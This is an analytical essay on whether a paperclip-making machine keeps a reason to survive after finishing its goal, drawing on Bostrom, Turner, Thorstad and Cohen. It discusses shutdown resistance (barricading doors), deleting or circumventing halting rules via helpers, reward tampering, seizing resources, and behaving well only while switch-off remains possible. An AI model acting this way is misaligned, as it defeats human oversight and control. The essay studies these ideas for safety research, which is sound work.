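Gallow doesn't think examples like this refute the thesis of instrumental convergence, which concerns what agents are *likely* to do. That is the reason for his test with random desires. In a one-off choice between any two actions, they are as likely to favour one as the other, but this says little about survival as a means, since the point of surviving is to be able to make further choices. He does go on to sequences of choices, where he finds that Sia is more likely than not to preserve her desires in many simple cases, and that she leans towards options that lead to more choices later. (He also finds a lean towards actions that leave less to chance.)

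Gallow gives a counterexample to the idea that favouring more choices means favouring survival. Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans start with roulette, because only one takes the safe option straight away. So if she picks a plan and sticks to it, she will probably start by risking her life.

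Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", with some grains of truth. His method is the useful part for thinking about a machine that has completed its goal. It is to ask what a particular agent with a particular goal would gain by surviving. If the goal is an errand, surviving helps the agent only until the errand is done.

### Goals with no last paperclip

If a machine wants as many paperclips as possible, making more of them doesn't weaken its reason to survive. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips, and it expects to make another 1,000 if it stays on. If there are already 32, staying on adds 1,032 − 32 = 1,000 to its utility. If there are already a million, staying on still adds 1,000.

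An open-ended goal needn't give such a strong reason to survive, though. If each paperclip matters less than the one before, the reason weakens as the machine makes more. With utility n/(n + 1) for n paperclips, going from 32 to 33 adds only 33/34 − 32/33, or about 0.0009. The gain never reaches zero, but it may become so small that almost anything else the machine cares about would outweigh it. If the machine cares about nothing else, even a tiny gain is enough reason to survive.

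### What most reward functions favour

The best-known mathematical result about avoiding shutdown seems to conflict with the argument from completion. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal, in a particular sense, for an agent to avoid shutdown. A reward function can surely describe a finishable goal, so whether the conflict is real depends on exactly what the paper proved.

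The model is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is average-optimal if it achieves the highest possible average reward per step over an infinitely long future. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

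Turner and colleagues determine what "most" reward functions favour by taking a reward function, reshuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way, and counting the results. Suppose a machine can end up permanently in the workshop, in the storeroom or switched off, and the rewards for these are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so an average-optimal machine avoids shutdown in the other four. With a hundred possible end states instead of three, being off would get the highest reward in only 1% of the orders. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where being eaten by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open.

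Average-optimality gives no weight to a reward that comes only once. Turner and colleagues themselves note that average reward ignores temporary rewards. If the machine gets 1 for completing the thirty-second paperclip and 0 at every other step, its average reward is one millionth over a million steps and zero over an infinite future. Every policy therefore ties, including switching off immediately without making any paperclips. By this standard, the machine has no reason to survive even before it finishes, and no reason to make paperclips.

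There are two ways to try to bring the achievement goal back into the argument. The first is to discount later rewards, as Ring and Orseau do, instead of averaging them. The machine then has a reason to stay on until it succeeds. Afterwards every future is worth 0, so staying on and shutting down are tied again. But the general result about shutdown applies to average reward. For discounted reward, Turner and colleagues have a narrower theorem, which requires symmetries they describe as hard to satisfy.

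The second way is to give the machine a reward of 1 at *every* step once it has made 32 paperclips. This makes the average reward positive, but the modeller must then choose a reward for being off. If there is only one off state and its reward is 0, the machine must stay on forever to keep receiving reward, even though the goal was only to have made the paperclips.

A faithful model needs two off states, one for a machine that had made its 32 paperclips and one for a machine that hadn't, and two matching on states. The successful states get 1 and the unsuccessful ones get 0. In the model's simplest form, the machine can settle permanently in any of the four. There are six ways to distribute the two 1s. In one, only being off is best, in another, only staying on is best, and the other four are ties, including the original distribution. Turner and colleagues count only the cases in which one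 side is strictly better, which here leaves one case for each side. Their theorem remains correct, but it doesn't imply that a machine with a finished achievement goal would resist shutdown.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a related problem about counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps agents would go, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the second answer, but it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to the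 agent's behaviour.

Thorstad's more basic objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. In one example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Most reshufflings of those numbers would lead it to stay on, but they aren't its values, so they give it no reason to do anything. Likewise, the finished paperclip machine is indifferent to being shut down, no matter how many other machines with reshuffled rewards would resist it.

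The counting could still matter to someone who doesn't know what an agent values. If a slightly different training run could easily have produced any of the reshuffled values, we should expect many trained agents to avoid shutdown. Thorstad doubts that a small change in training could so easily produce such different values. A person who helps an old lady across the road wasn't just lucky to end up without a desire to rob her, and a capable system trained on reasonable data might be no more likely to acquire terrible values by accident. Turner and colleagues accept that some reward functions may be more likely in practice than others. Thorstad's comparison with a well-brought-up human doesn't settle how reliably training produces the intended values, which is an empirical question.

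Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing power over humanity, which is the danger such theorems are meant to establish. Tarsney is a little more favourable, finding "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but he thinks the claim may predict little unless we know something substantial about an agent's final goals. He makes a partial exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

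We do know the paperclip machine's final goal, so we can check both numbers in 1 − 1 = 0. The first is the machine's expected utility if it stays on, which can't be higher than 1. The second is its expected utility if it doesn't stay on, which is 1 only if the machine is completely certain that there are 32 paperclips in the box.

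## Doubt about the result as a reason to keep checking

A careful machine would not be completely certain that it had met its goal. One of the 32 paperclips might be cracked, or the machine might have counted one twice. Bostrom builds an argument on such doubts in the footnote that the number 32 comes from. After an agent that maximises expected utility has made its 32 paperclips, it could use spare resources to check that they all meet the specification, and correct any that don't. It could then run more batches of tests, each adding far less expected utility than the one before. As long as no other action had a higher expected utility, the agent would keep testing and keep acquiring resources to test with.

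Bostrom later included the argument in a book. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on that book, summarises it with an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent has apparently made them, it always prefers becoming more certain that there are really ten to doing nothing. In this later version, the agent can also doubt its own mind, since it might have hallucinated making the paperclips or have false memories of making them. Counting them again does little to settle whether they exist, so the agent might want more computing power to think the matter through.

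Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse tells to fill a cauldron with water and which causes a flood. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that estimates the expected score of each available action and picks a high-scoring one. Although the broom gets no extra points for extra buckets, if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability. It fetches more water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

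Doubt about what counts as the brim is doubt about what the goal means, and observing more accurately won't remove it. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's footnote, expects doubt about the goal's meaning to be the main doubt left once the paperclip machine has taken a few pictures of its work, and thinks any half-decent program would then ask the user. Another commenter replies that it would ask the user, and would then find something else to do that made it slightly more confident.

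### Why certainty is out of reach

An ideal reasoner changes its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state in odds. A probability of 0.99 is the same as odds of 99 to 1. When the agent observes something, it multiplies its odds by a ratio:

**new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the goal is met ÷ probability of the observation if it is not)**

Suppose the machine starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its batch is good, and has an inspection that always passes a good batch and catches 90% of bad ones. A bad batch passes one time in ten, so a pass is ten times as likely if the batch is good. The odds rise to 990 to 1 after one pass and 9,900 to 1 after two. The machine's residual doubt, the probability that it has not met its goal, falls from 0.01 to about 0.001 and then to about 0.0001.

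Certainty would require infinite odds, and multiplying finite odds by finite ratios never produces them. Only an observation that could not occur if the goal had failed would provide infinite odds. A machine that gives any probability to hallucination can't make such an observation, because a hallucination could contain anything. One commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* states the general rule that no finite amount of information moves such a reasoner from a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to exactly 0 or 1. Another points out that the problem extends beyond physical objects. A machine that has to calculate pi to ten decimal places could have made a mistake, so it too has a reason to check its work.

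Real computers can reach certainty by rounding. In the usual 64-bit format, a computer stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1, so the paperclip machine would become certain after about fifteen passes. If it stored its doubt instead of the probability, this would take more than three hundred passes. An agent that could improve its own software would have a very small reason to fix the rounding.

Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to a program that never evaluates checking as an option. One commenter on the puzzle describes a script that finds the prime factors of a number by trial and error. The script runs its steps and ends, and it verifies its answer only if someone adds steps for that. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need added steps, because it compares all the actions open to it, and recounting the box is one of them.

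### The value of one more check

Whether the machine should recount depends on how much it expects to gain:

**value of a check = residual doubt × chance that the check finds and repairs the fault − cost of the check**

Suppose the doubt is 0.01, each check finds and repairs 90% of the remaining faults, and each check lowers the machine's utility by 0.0005.

| Check | Doubt beforehand | Expected gain | Cost | Net value |
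|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Third | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | −0.00041 |

The machine checks twice and stops. It still has a doubt of about 0.0001, but removing most of that would lose more than it gained. If checking had no downside, the third check would be worth 0.00009, the fourth 0.000009, and so on, and the machine would never stop.

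Any fixed loss of utility per check would eventually make the machine stop, and the size of the loss hardly affects when. If each check lost one billionth of a unit, which is 500,000 times less than in the table, the machine would stop after seven checks. The gain shrinks tenfold each time, so it soon drops below any fixed loss. For checking to go on forever, the loss has to be zero or keep falling too. Bostrom expects it to keep falling for an agent with mature technology, which could gather resources from space while giving up less and less to do so. He argues that such an agent might go on using them to improve its position indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns.

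The table also makes the generous assumption that every check catches 90% of whatever the earlier ones missed. If steel and painted plastic look the same through the machine's camera, a second look through that camera won't catch anything the first one missed. A machine that only repeated the same check would run out of useful checks quite soon, even if checking used no resources. To keep going, it would have to find new kinds of check, such as a different instrument or a second opinion. New kinds of check usually need new equipment, so the link between checking and resources is stronger than the picture of endless recounting suggests.

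Checking may not be the best remedy. One commenter on the puzzle writes that "redundancy helps", and a machine allowed to make more than 32 paperclips can make a spare. Suppose each paperclip has an independent 1 in 3,200 chance of being cracked. The chance that at least one of 32 is cracked is then about 0.01. With 33 paperclips, the machine falls short only if at least two are cracked, which has a chance of about 0.00005. One spare reduces the risk more than two inspections do. But a spare doesn't protect against a false memory, and a machine that must make *exactly* 32 can't use one.

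### Costs that count for the machine

The first of Bostrom's two conditions for his argument is that the agent loses nothing relevant by using more resources. The finished paperclip machine meets this condition, since it has no other use for its wire and electricity. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. That is probably true, and it gives the owner a good reason to switch the machine off, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to stop.

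Designers can make the machine take the cost of checking into account by deducting it from the machine's utility. If each day's electricity deducts 0.001, a check that takes half a day deducts 0.0005, as in the table. One commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* thinks a resource cost is the simplest solution, and adds that it must also apply to any agents that the machine gets to act on its behalf. Otherwise the machine could have them do its checking without a deduction. Another commenter suggests giving the machine the goal of making 32 paperclips and halting as quickly as possible. The machine would then stop checking once halting was worth more to it than reducing its remaining doubt.

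People in both discussions also propose a budget, such as a maximum amount of energy or computing time. If there is no price on use within the budget, the machine has a reason to use all of it on checks, however little the last of them achieve. But a budget limits the damage when the designers have set the price too low. Both methods require someone to define which energy counts as the machine's own. The commenter who proposes an energy limit says it would have to cover all activity under the machine's control, which is hard to specify for a machine that can build other machines or persuade people to help it.

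### Something better to do

The other condition is that no alternative action has a higher expected utility. A machine whose only goal is complete meets this condition easily. Actions that don't affect the paperclips leave its expected utility at, say, 0.9999, so a check that raises it to 0.99999 is better than any of them.

Competing aims can stop an agent from checking without removing its reason to survive. People also have doubts about things they have done, but few of them spend the day going back to see whether they locked the front door, because they have other things to do. A machine with the sweeping bonus of 0.001 a day gives up half a day's bonus, or 0.0005, for each half-day check. It therefore stops after two checks, as before, but still has a reason to survive because it can keep earning the bonus.

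Other aims also compete with checking only while something is scarce. A machine with enough material could build a second machine to do the checking while it swept the floor. If those aims can also be finished, the machine will have doubts about them too. A machine whose goals are 32 paperclips and a clean floor can achieve both and then spend its time checking each one.

Some goals rule out extreme checking. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* would tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. If a machine can't correctly understand the last part, the commenter argues, we have no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either. This instruction does seem to exclude turning the town into a paperclip-counting computer. But the machine can doubt whether it has left the world undisturbed, so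 it may have reason to check that too.

Boredom is another proposed remedy. People get bored of rechecking and stop, and one of the puzzle's commenters suggests building a machine that does the same. Soares agrees that designers could program a system to get bored, but points out that they don't have to. A program can keep searching for better actions indefinitely.

### Checks that do more harm than good

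Checking a result can also damage it. Suppose the goal is to have 32 paperclips in the box at noon on Friday, and each inspection has a 0.0002 chance of bending one out of shape without the machine noticing. Even if checking has no other downside, the third inspection adds 0.00009 to the chance of success and subtracts about 0.0002, so the machine stops inspecting after the second. This risk doesn't deter a machine whose goal is only to *have made* 32 paperclips, because bending one now can't undo that.

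Checking on a large scale could also provoke people to resist. How much this matters depends on whether the machine has more paperclips to make. Suppose a machine must make a batch of 32 paperclips every year, and each batch is worth 1. It considers seizing a power station to run a more thorough check, which would raise its chance of success this year by one in a billion. If there is a one in a million chance that people respond by dismantling the machine, and it would then lose ten future batches, the expected loss is 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵. This is ten thousand times the expected gain, so the machine should not seize the power station.

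A machine with a single batch to make has no future batches to protect. If people dismantle it, it loses only the chance to do more checking, which by now is worth almost nothing. It would have a reason to start with checks that nobody would notice, but once it ran out of those, the risk of resistance would not deter it from the others. A yearly goal may therefore be safer than a one-off goal with respect to checking, but it gives the machine a strong reason to survive every year, since there is always another batch to make.

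The argument about yearly goals works best while people can still stop the machine. For an agent powerful enough to ignore them, the risk of resistance might be smaller than the remaining doubt about the paperclips. Someone could then argue that after thousands of recounts, even stranger risks might be more likely than a miscount, such as setting off an unforeseen natural disaster or angering an all-powerful creator. The risk of a disaster is a reasonable concern, since huge projects do have unforeseen physical effects. The risk of angering a creator is a much weaker reason to stop, because a creator who punishes excessive checking is no more plausible than one who punishes carelessness.

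### Deadlines

Once a deadline has passed, it removes the reason to check because repairs are useless. After noon on Friday, adding a missing paperclip to the box would not help, so the chance that a check finds *and repairs* the fault is zero.

The usual measure of the value of information gives the same answer. Bostrom describes it as the difference between what an agent can expect from its best decisions with the information and from its best decisions without it. Information that will never affect any of the agent's decisions is therefore worth nothing to it, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake. The paperclip machine doesn't, so information about its paperclips is valuable to it only while it can still act on that information.

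Deadlines also limit the resources a machine will devote to checking beforehand. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons should make long-term investments in infrastructure or intelligence less valuable than direct work on the problem. If a machine finishes on Tuesday and its deadline is Friday, it may spend all three days checking if checking has no downside, but it has no use for a laboratory that would take a year to build.

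An instruction to do something "as soon as possible" sets no deadline. After Gallow's agent Sia has put the milk on the table, she could still doubt that it is there, and she is no longer in a hurry. She might then do all the things that were irrational while the milk was still in the shop. How long this lasts depends on how her designers turned "as soon as possible" into numbers. If the milk loses 1% of its original value each minute, correcting a failed delivery is worthless after 100 minutes, so Sia has a deadline after all. If the milk loses half its remaining value each minute, correcting the failure is always worth something, although after an hour it is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of its original value.

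Even a fixed deadline leaves the machine a small reason to keep checking, because its clock may be wrong. Suppose that a week after the deadline the machine sees a 0.0001 probability that something is wrong with the paperclips, and a one in a million chance that it is not yet noon on Friday. If a check would repair 90% of faults, it is worth 0.0001 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ = 9 × 10⁻¹¹. A perfectly rational machine would still run the check if it were free and the machine had nothing else to do. In practice almost any charge would stop it, so a deadline together with a small charge for electricity is a much better remedy than either alone.

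### Halting at a set probability

Designers could instead tell the machine to stop once it is sure enough. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers replacing a goal G with the goal of achieving G with probability *p*, for some *p* below 1. This seems to start a regress, because the machine could never be fully certain that its probability had reached *p*, so it would check that, and then check the check. Yet programmers routinely write programs that stop when they meet a condition.

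The post's solution is that the machine only needs to be *p* certain, even if it doesn't know that it is. Suppose its program contains an instruction to halt when the probability of G passes 0.995. The paperclip machine starts at 0.99, passes one inspection, reaches about 0.999 and halts, without having to assess its own certainty.

This solves the puzzle if the condition is a rule in the program, but one commenter on the post explains that it causes problems if the designers write the condition into the utility function. The machine then cares about its own confidence, which may conflict with its interest in having accurate beliefs. It could satisfy its goal by tampering with its confidence and leaving the paperclips as they are. It would also care whether its confidence had *really* passed *p*, which brings back the regress. Another commenter thinks it perfectly sensible to build an agent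 to be fully certain of its own probabilities. The first commenter allows that this may be possible, but doubts that the certainty would last in an agent that kept rewriting itself.

A halting rule in the program has its own weakness, because it leaves the machine's goal unchanged. The same commenter expects the rule to work in a machine that can't improve itself and doesn't know the rule is there. If the machine knows about the rule, it may plan around it, for example by building a helper without the rule before its confidence reaches *p*. If it can rewrite its own program, it will probably delete the rule, since the rule only gets in the way of making G more likely.

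How strong this reason is depends on where the designers set *p*. With the costs in the table, a rule at 0.995 halts the machine after one check and makes it forgo a second check worth 0.0004. It has a reason to delete the rule if doing so costs less than that. If the designers set *p* at 0.9998, the rule halts the machine after two checks, which is when it would have stopped anyway, and deleting the rule gains it nothing. So an agent that can modify itself will leave the rule alone when the rule is redundant, and has a reason to remove it when it isn't. If checking is free, no value of *p* below 1 is safe from deletion. (An agent that chooses *all* its actions by a threshold, and never maximises in the first place, is a different design.)

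### Who has to do the checking

The machine's reason to survive depends on how much of the checking would still happen if someone switched it off. If nobody else will check the paperclips, the two worthwhile checks in the table give it a reason to survive of 0.0085 + 0.0004 = 0.0089. That is a little over a hundredth of the 0.7 it had at ten paperclips, but it may still be enough for the machine to barricade the door, since it has all its wire to spare.

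Now suppose the worker will inspect the batch and can find and fix problems as well as the machine can. The machine could then contribute only the second check, and its reason to survive falls to 0.0004. If the worker will inspect the batch twice, the machine has no check worth adding, so it has no reason to survive even though it still doubts the result. It would have a reason if checks used no resources, because it could always add one more to the worker's. It would also have one if it seriously doubted its own mind, because it might have hallucinated the worker as well as the paperclips.

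Another agent can also continue the checking after the machine is switched off. Soares considers a system designed with the goal of being suspended whenever someone presses a button. It might let itself be suspended while a child agent it had built kept filling the cauldron, in case the system was wrong about whether anyone had pressed the button. The system would not resist being switched off, but there would still be a flood.

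If the worker can spot a cracked paperclip but can't bend wire, the machine has to do the repair, which gives it a reason to object to being scrapped. It has much less reason to object to being switched off, because it loses almost nothing if it expects the worker to switch it on again when a paperclip turns out to be cracked.

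## Protecting a finished result

Suppose the machine has inspected its work and is certain that all 32 paperclips are sound and in the box. It no longer needs to check what it has already done, but it may still have a reason to stay on and guard the paperclips against what could happen next, such as a fire in the workshop.

Guarding a result also takes longer than checking it. The machine might do all its worthwhile checking in an afternoon, but to guard the result it has to be running whenever a threat arises.

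A machine whose goal is to *have made* 32 paperclips has no reason to guard them afterwards, since nothing can undo its success. If it still had doubts, it might protect the paperclips until it had finished inspecting them, but only for the sake of the inspection. A machine with the maintenance goal of keeping 32 paperclips in existence has a reason to guard them however sure it is that they exist now.

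### Ten years in the box

Suppose the goal is that the 32 paperclips still exist in ten years. If the machine is off, there is a 2% chance each year that something destroys them. If it is on, the chance is 0.5%, because it can put out a small fire but can't do much about an earthquake. Assume that each year's risk is independent and that nobody replaces lost paperclips. The chance that they last is then 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951 with the machine on and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 with it off, so the strength of its reason to survive is 0.951 − 0.817 = 0.134.

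That is about a fifth of the 0.7 it had when it had made ten paperclips, but fifteen times what it gained from the two worthwhile checks. If the goal were only to have made the paperclips, the sum would be 1 − 1 = 0.

The result depends heavily on how far away the date is:

| Years until the date | Chance they last, machine on | Chance they last, machine off | Reason to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
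| 1 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.817 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.133 | 0.473 |
| 500 | 0.082 | 0.00004 | 0.082 |

The machine's reason to survive is greatest when the date is a little over ninety years away. For more distant dates, the machine is so likely to lose the paperclips anyway that its presence makes less difference. If the goal is that the paperclips should *always* exist, and the yearly risks never change, then the chance of success is zero whether the machine is on or off, so the machine has no reason to survive.

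The machine does have a reason to survive after it finishes making paperclips if it can keep reducing the risk that they are destroyed. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.5% and the machine halves it every year forever. The chance that the paperclips last forever is then about 0.99. If the risk stays at 2% a year when the machine is off, that chance is zero. The machine's reason to survive, measured as the difference between the two chances, is about 0.99, which is more than it ever was while the machine was making the paperclips.

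### Ever stronger defences

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent might have reason to keep reducing the risk to what it values. Even if it cared, as an end, only about what happens in a small region of space, such as its home planet, he thinks it would have reason to gather resources from far outside that region. It could use them to build computers that work out better uses for the region and to build "ever-more robust defenses" around it.

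Each improvement would achieve less than the one before. If the paperclip machine has to keep its box safe for ten years and halves the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.25%, its chance of success rises by 2.4 percentage points. The next two halvings add 1.2 and 0.6 points. As with checking, the machine will keep making improvements only if each one also takes less effort than the last. For Bostrom's agent, the effort could fall very far, because launching a single self-reproducing space probe could be enough to begin colonising much of the observable universe.

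Discounting the future doesn't obviously stop an agent from protecting a finished result. An agent that cares less about later years will now see little value in a wall it might build in a century, but Bostrom points out that the resources needed to build the wall would also be spent in a century. Suppose the agent halves the weight of everything for each year of delay, and a defence will use resources worth 1 in year 50 and bring a benefit worth 2 soon afterwards. The agent gives both amounts very little weight today, but in year 50 the defence will still be worth building.

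Bostrom limits the claim to agents that can gather resources easily. An agent without the technology may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort, and one with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything within reach. The paperclip machine would probably buy a better lock and acquire nothing more. The argument also applies only to an agent that cares about the future state of its region. For an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, Bostrom relies instead on the agent's doubt about whether it has made them.

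### An agent that has secured its reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward by tampering "won't be inclined to stop". *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (*AI Magazine*, 2022), made a fuller argument about what such an agent would do next.

Their main example starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward. In the agent's experience, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines the reward, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will conclude that it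 should maximise the number the camera sees, whether or not the world is good. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the example for general readers.

Cohen explains the six assumptions behind the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In outline, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
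2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what it can gain by learning more.
3. It doesn't start out strongly biased towards the hypothesis its designers want, here that reward depends on the box.
4. It can test the rival hypotheses at little cost.
5. If it has a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action would probably let it take control of its reward.
6. It can probably beat less capable agents, including humans, in a contest that it is possible to win.

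Suppose all six hold, and the agent has a card with a 1 on it fixed in front of its camera, so it is getting the highest possible reward. When an interviewer suggested that it could seal off its surroundings and keep people out, Cohen asked, "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen says that if the agent can raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will do so. The gain is less than one in a million, but no other action would gain it more.

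The Conversation concludes that the agent would never stop protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. More energy could always reduce the danger a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

Reward that arrives at every step works like a maintenance goal. Getting a reward of 1 today doesn't ensure a reward of 1 tomorrow, so the agent has to defend its success for as long as it cares about future reward. It would have nothing to defend if its only reward were for an event that was already over.

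Cohen accepts that an agent might also seek power without having fooled its camera. If it were convinced that its reward really came from the magic box, it might seek power to make sure that the world stayed good. But if the reward measured how satisfied a particular person was, taking over the world might well leave that person dissatisfied.

### Does the agent want reward at all?

Alex Turner, who worked on the theorems about avoiding shutdown, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes an agent during training by strengthening whatever led to the reward, and rejects the picture of an agent that wants reward. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. The robot may later learn that pressing a button produces the reward, but this training has given it no reason to want the button pressed.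 It may even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

Turner also denies that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but the resulting animals do not aim to do so. He concedes that AIXI would behave as feared, but doubts that real trained systems are approaching that design.

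Cohen's reply concerns agents that must learn new tasks as they go. Such an agent might play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out early what raises the score, then deliberately raise it. Cohen doubts that an agent could collect reward far better than any human without trying to. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern likewise considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. Turner has since added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of its environment.

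Turner's objection is a good reason not to assume that an agent trained with reward will want reward, but a weaker reason to expect that the agent won't guard anything. A robot that wants the rubbish to *stay* in the bin has something to guard even if it doesn't care about its reward. A footnote to Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope, who expects that an AI would probably want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse.

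Another objection, raised in Cohen's interview, is that an agent clever enough to build a comet defence could presumably edit its own memory so that it always recorded maximal reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that this wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down, perhaps the next day. The agent would also have to stop anyone from undoing the edit. This seems right for an agent that cares about reward in the distant future, and the need to defend the edit is what makes such an agent dangerous.

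### Agents that break the assumptions

Cohen doesn't expect all six assumptions to hold for every agent. A chess program would probably violate the third. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is much simpler than one involving the Earth, a computer and code that decides who has won, so the program would have little reason to consider the more complex hypothesis.

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent whose design breaks the second assumption. The agent considers several plausible models of the world and judges each action by the model that gives it the lowest value. Suppose one model ties reward to the numbers typed on a certain keyboard, and another ties it to how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard might be worth 1 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, so the pessimistic agent values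 it at 0.1 at most. If doing its job is worth 0.8 under both models, the agent does that instead. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard just to learn which model was correct.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) propose design principles meant to remove an agent's instrumental reason to tamper with its reward in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The worry also doesn't apply to every kind of AI. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced systems that learn by imitation would probably not cause human extinction.

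These designs mostly address the risk that an agent will seize its reward. They don't show that an agent would leave an honestly achieved result unguarded, and the paperclip machine in the ten-year example hasn't tampered with anything.

### Would another guard do?

A result can need protection without needing the agent that produced it to be the guard.

Suppose the worker puts the paperclips in a vault that reduces the yearly risk to 0.5% even with the machine off. If the machine can't improve on that, its reason to survive is 0.951 − 0.951 = 0. If the vault only reduces the risk to 0.7%, the paperclips have a 0.932 chance of lasting, and the machine's reason to survive is 0.951 − 0.932 = 0.019. But if the machine could guard the first vault and cut the risk to 0.25%, its reason to survive would be 0.024. As with the second paperclip machine, a substitute completely removes the machine's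 reason to survive only if the machine can't add to the protection the substitute provides.

A human custodian might be as good a guard as the machine but less certain to stay. If a custodian who gives up leaves the paperclips with the original 2% risk, and would do so at the start if at all, then:

**reason to survive = chance that the custodian gives up × 0.134**

If the custodian has a one in ten chance of giving up, the machine's reason to survive has a value of 0.0134. The machine could reduce that value by choosing a more reliable custodian or appointing a second one, and either might be easier than defending its own power supply for ten years.

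The machine would have a different reason to distrust each kind of guard. It can inspect a vault thoroughly, and a vault has no goals that could change, but a vault can't respond to a danger that nobody planned for. A person can respond, but might retire or decide that the paperclips aren't worth the trouble. A copy of the machine could respond and would start with the right goal, but someone might later alter it. A vault may be enough for a single quiet year, but the machine would have much more reason to want a guard that can adapt and still shares its goal if the paperclips had to last a century.

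An agent's distrust is hardest to remove when the person offering to protect its result is also the threat. If the worker wants to melt the paperclips down for wire, a promise to look after them gives the agent little reassurance. In Cohen's argument, the people who might look after the camera are among the dangers to it.

Even in Cohen's argument, an agent doesn't have to do all the guarding itself, because other AI systems can be acceptable partners. One advanced agent might offer to create a helper that secured maximal reward for that agent and several others, and Cohen sees no reason for the others to refuse. Two equally powerful agents could share a comet defence, since it would protect both their rewards.

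The agent has to be running to receive the reward, so it would have a strong reason to stay on even if the camera had a perfect guard. Once its paperclips had a perfect guard, the paperclip machine would have no reason to stay on.

An agent whose result is already very safe may also be reluctant to change guards. Cohen similarly argues that an agent almost certain of maximal reward forever has more reason to avoid doing something nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart, because it might go wrong. Handing over to a new guard could be such a step. If the present arrangement has a one in ten billion chance of failing, a new guard with a one in a million chance is ten thousand times more likely to fail.

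### When the guard attracts the danger

People are unlikely to break into a drawer for 32 paperclips, but they may come to dismantle a machine that has barricaded a workshop to protect them. Suppose that leaving the machine on adds a 2.5% chance each year that such a struggle destroys the box, bringing the yearly risk to 3%. The paperclips then have a 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.737 chance of lasting ten years. With the machine off, the chance is still 0.817. The machine's reason to survive is 0.737 − 0.817 = −0.08, so it should prefer to be switched off.

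The machine would do better still to stay on and guard the paperclips discreetly, if it could. Taking down the barricade might remove the extra risk while keeping most of the benefit of having a guard. It has a reason to be switched off only if its mere presence causes trouble, or if it can't convince anyone that it has stopped being a nuisance.

Cohen makes a related argument about agents too weak to take over the world. People would switch off such an agent if it did anything that looked bad, so openly seizing its reward would be a poor way to get reward in the long run. This gives a weak agent a reason to behave well, but only while people can still switch it off. Cohen's sixth assumption describes an agent that the threat of being switched off no longer deters.

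### When guarding ends

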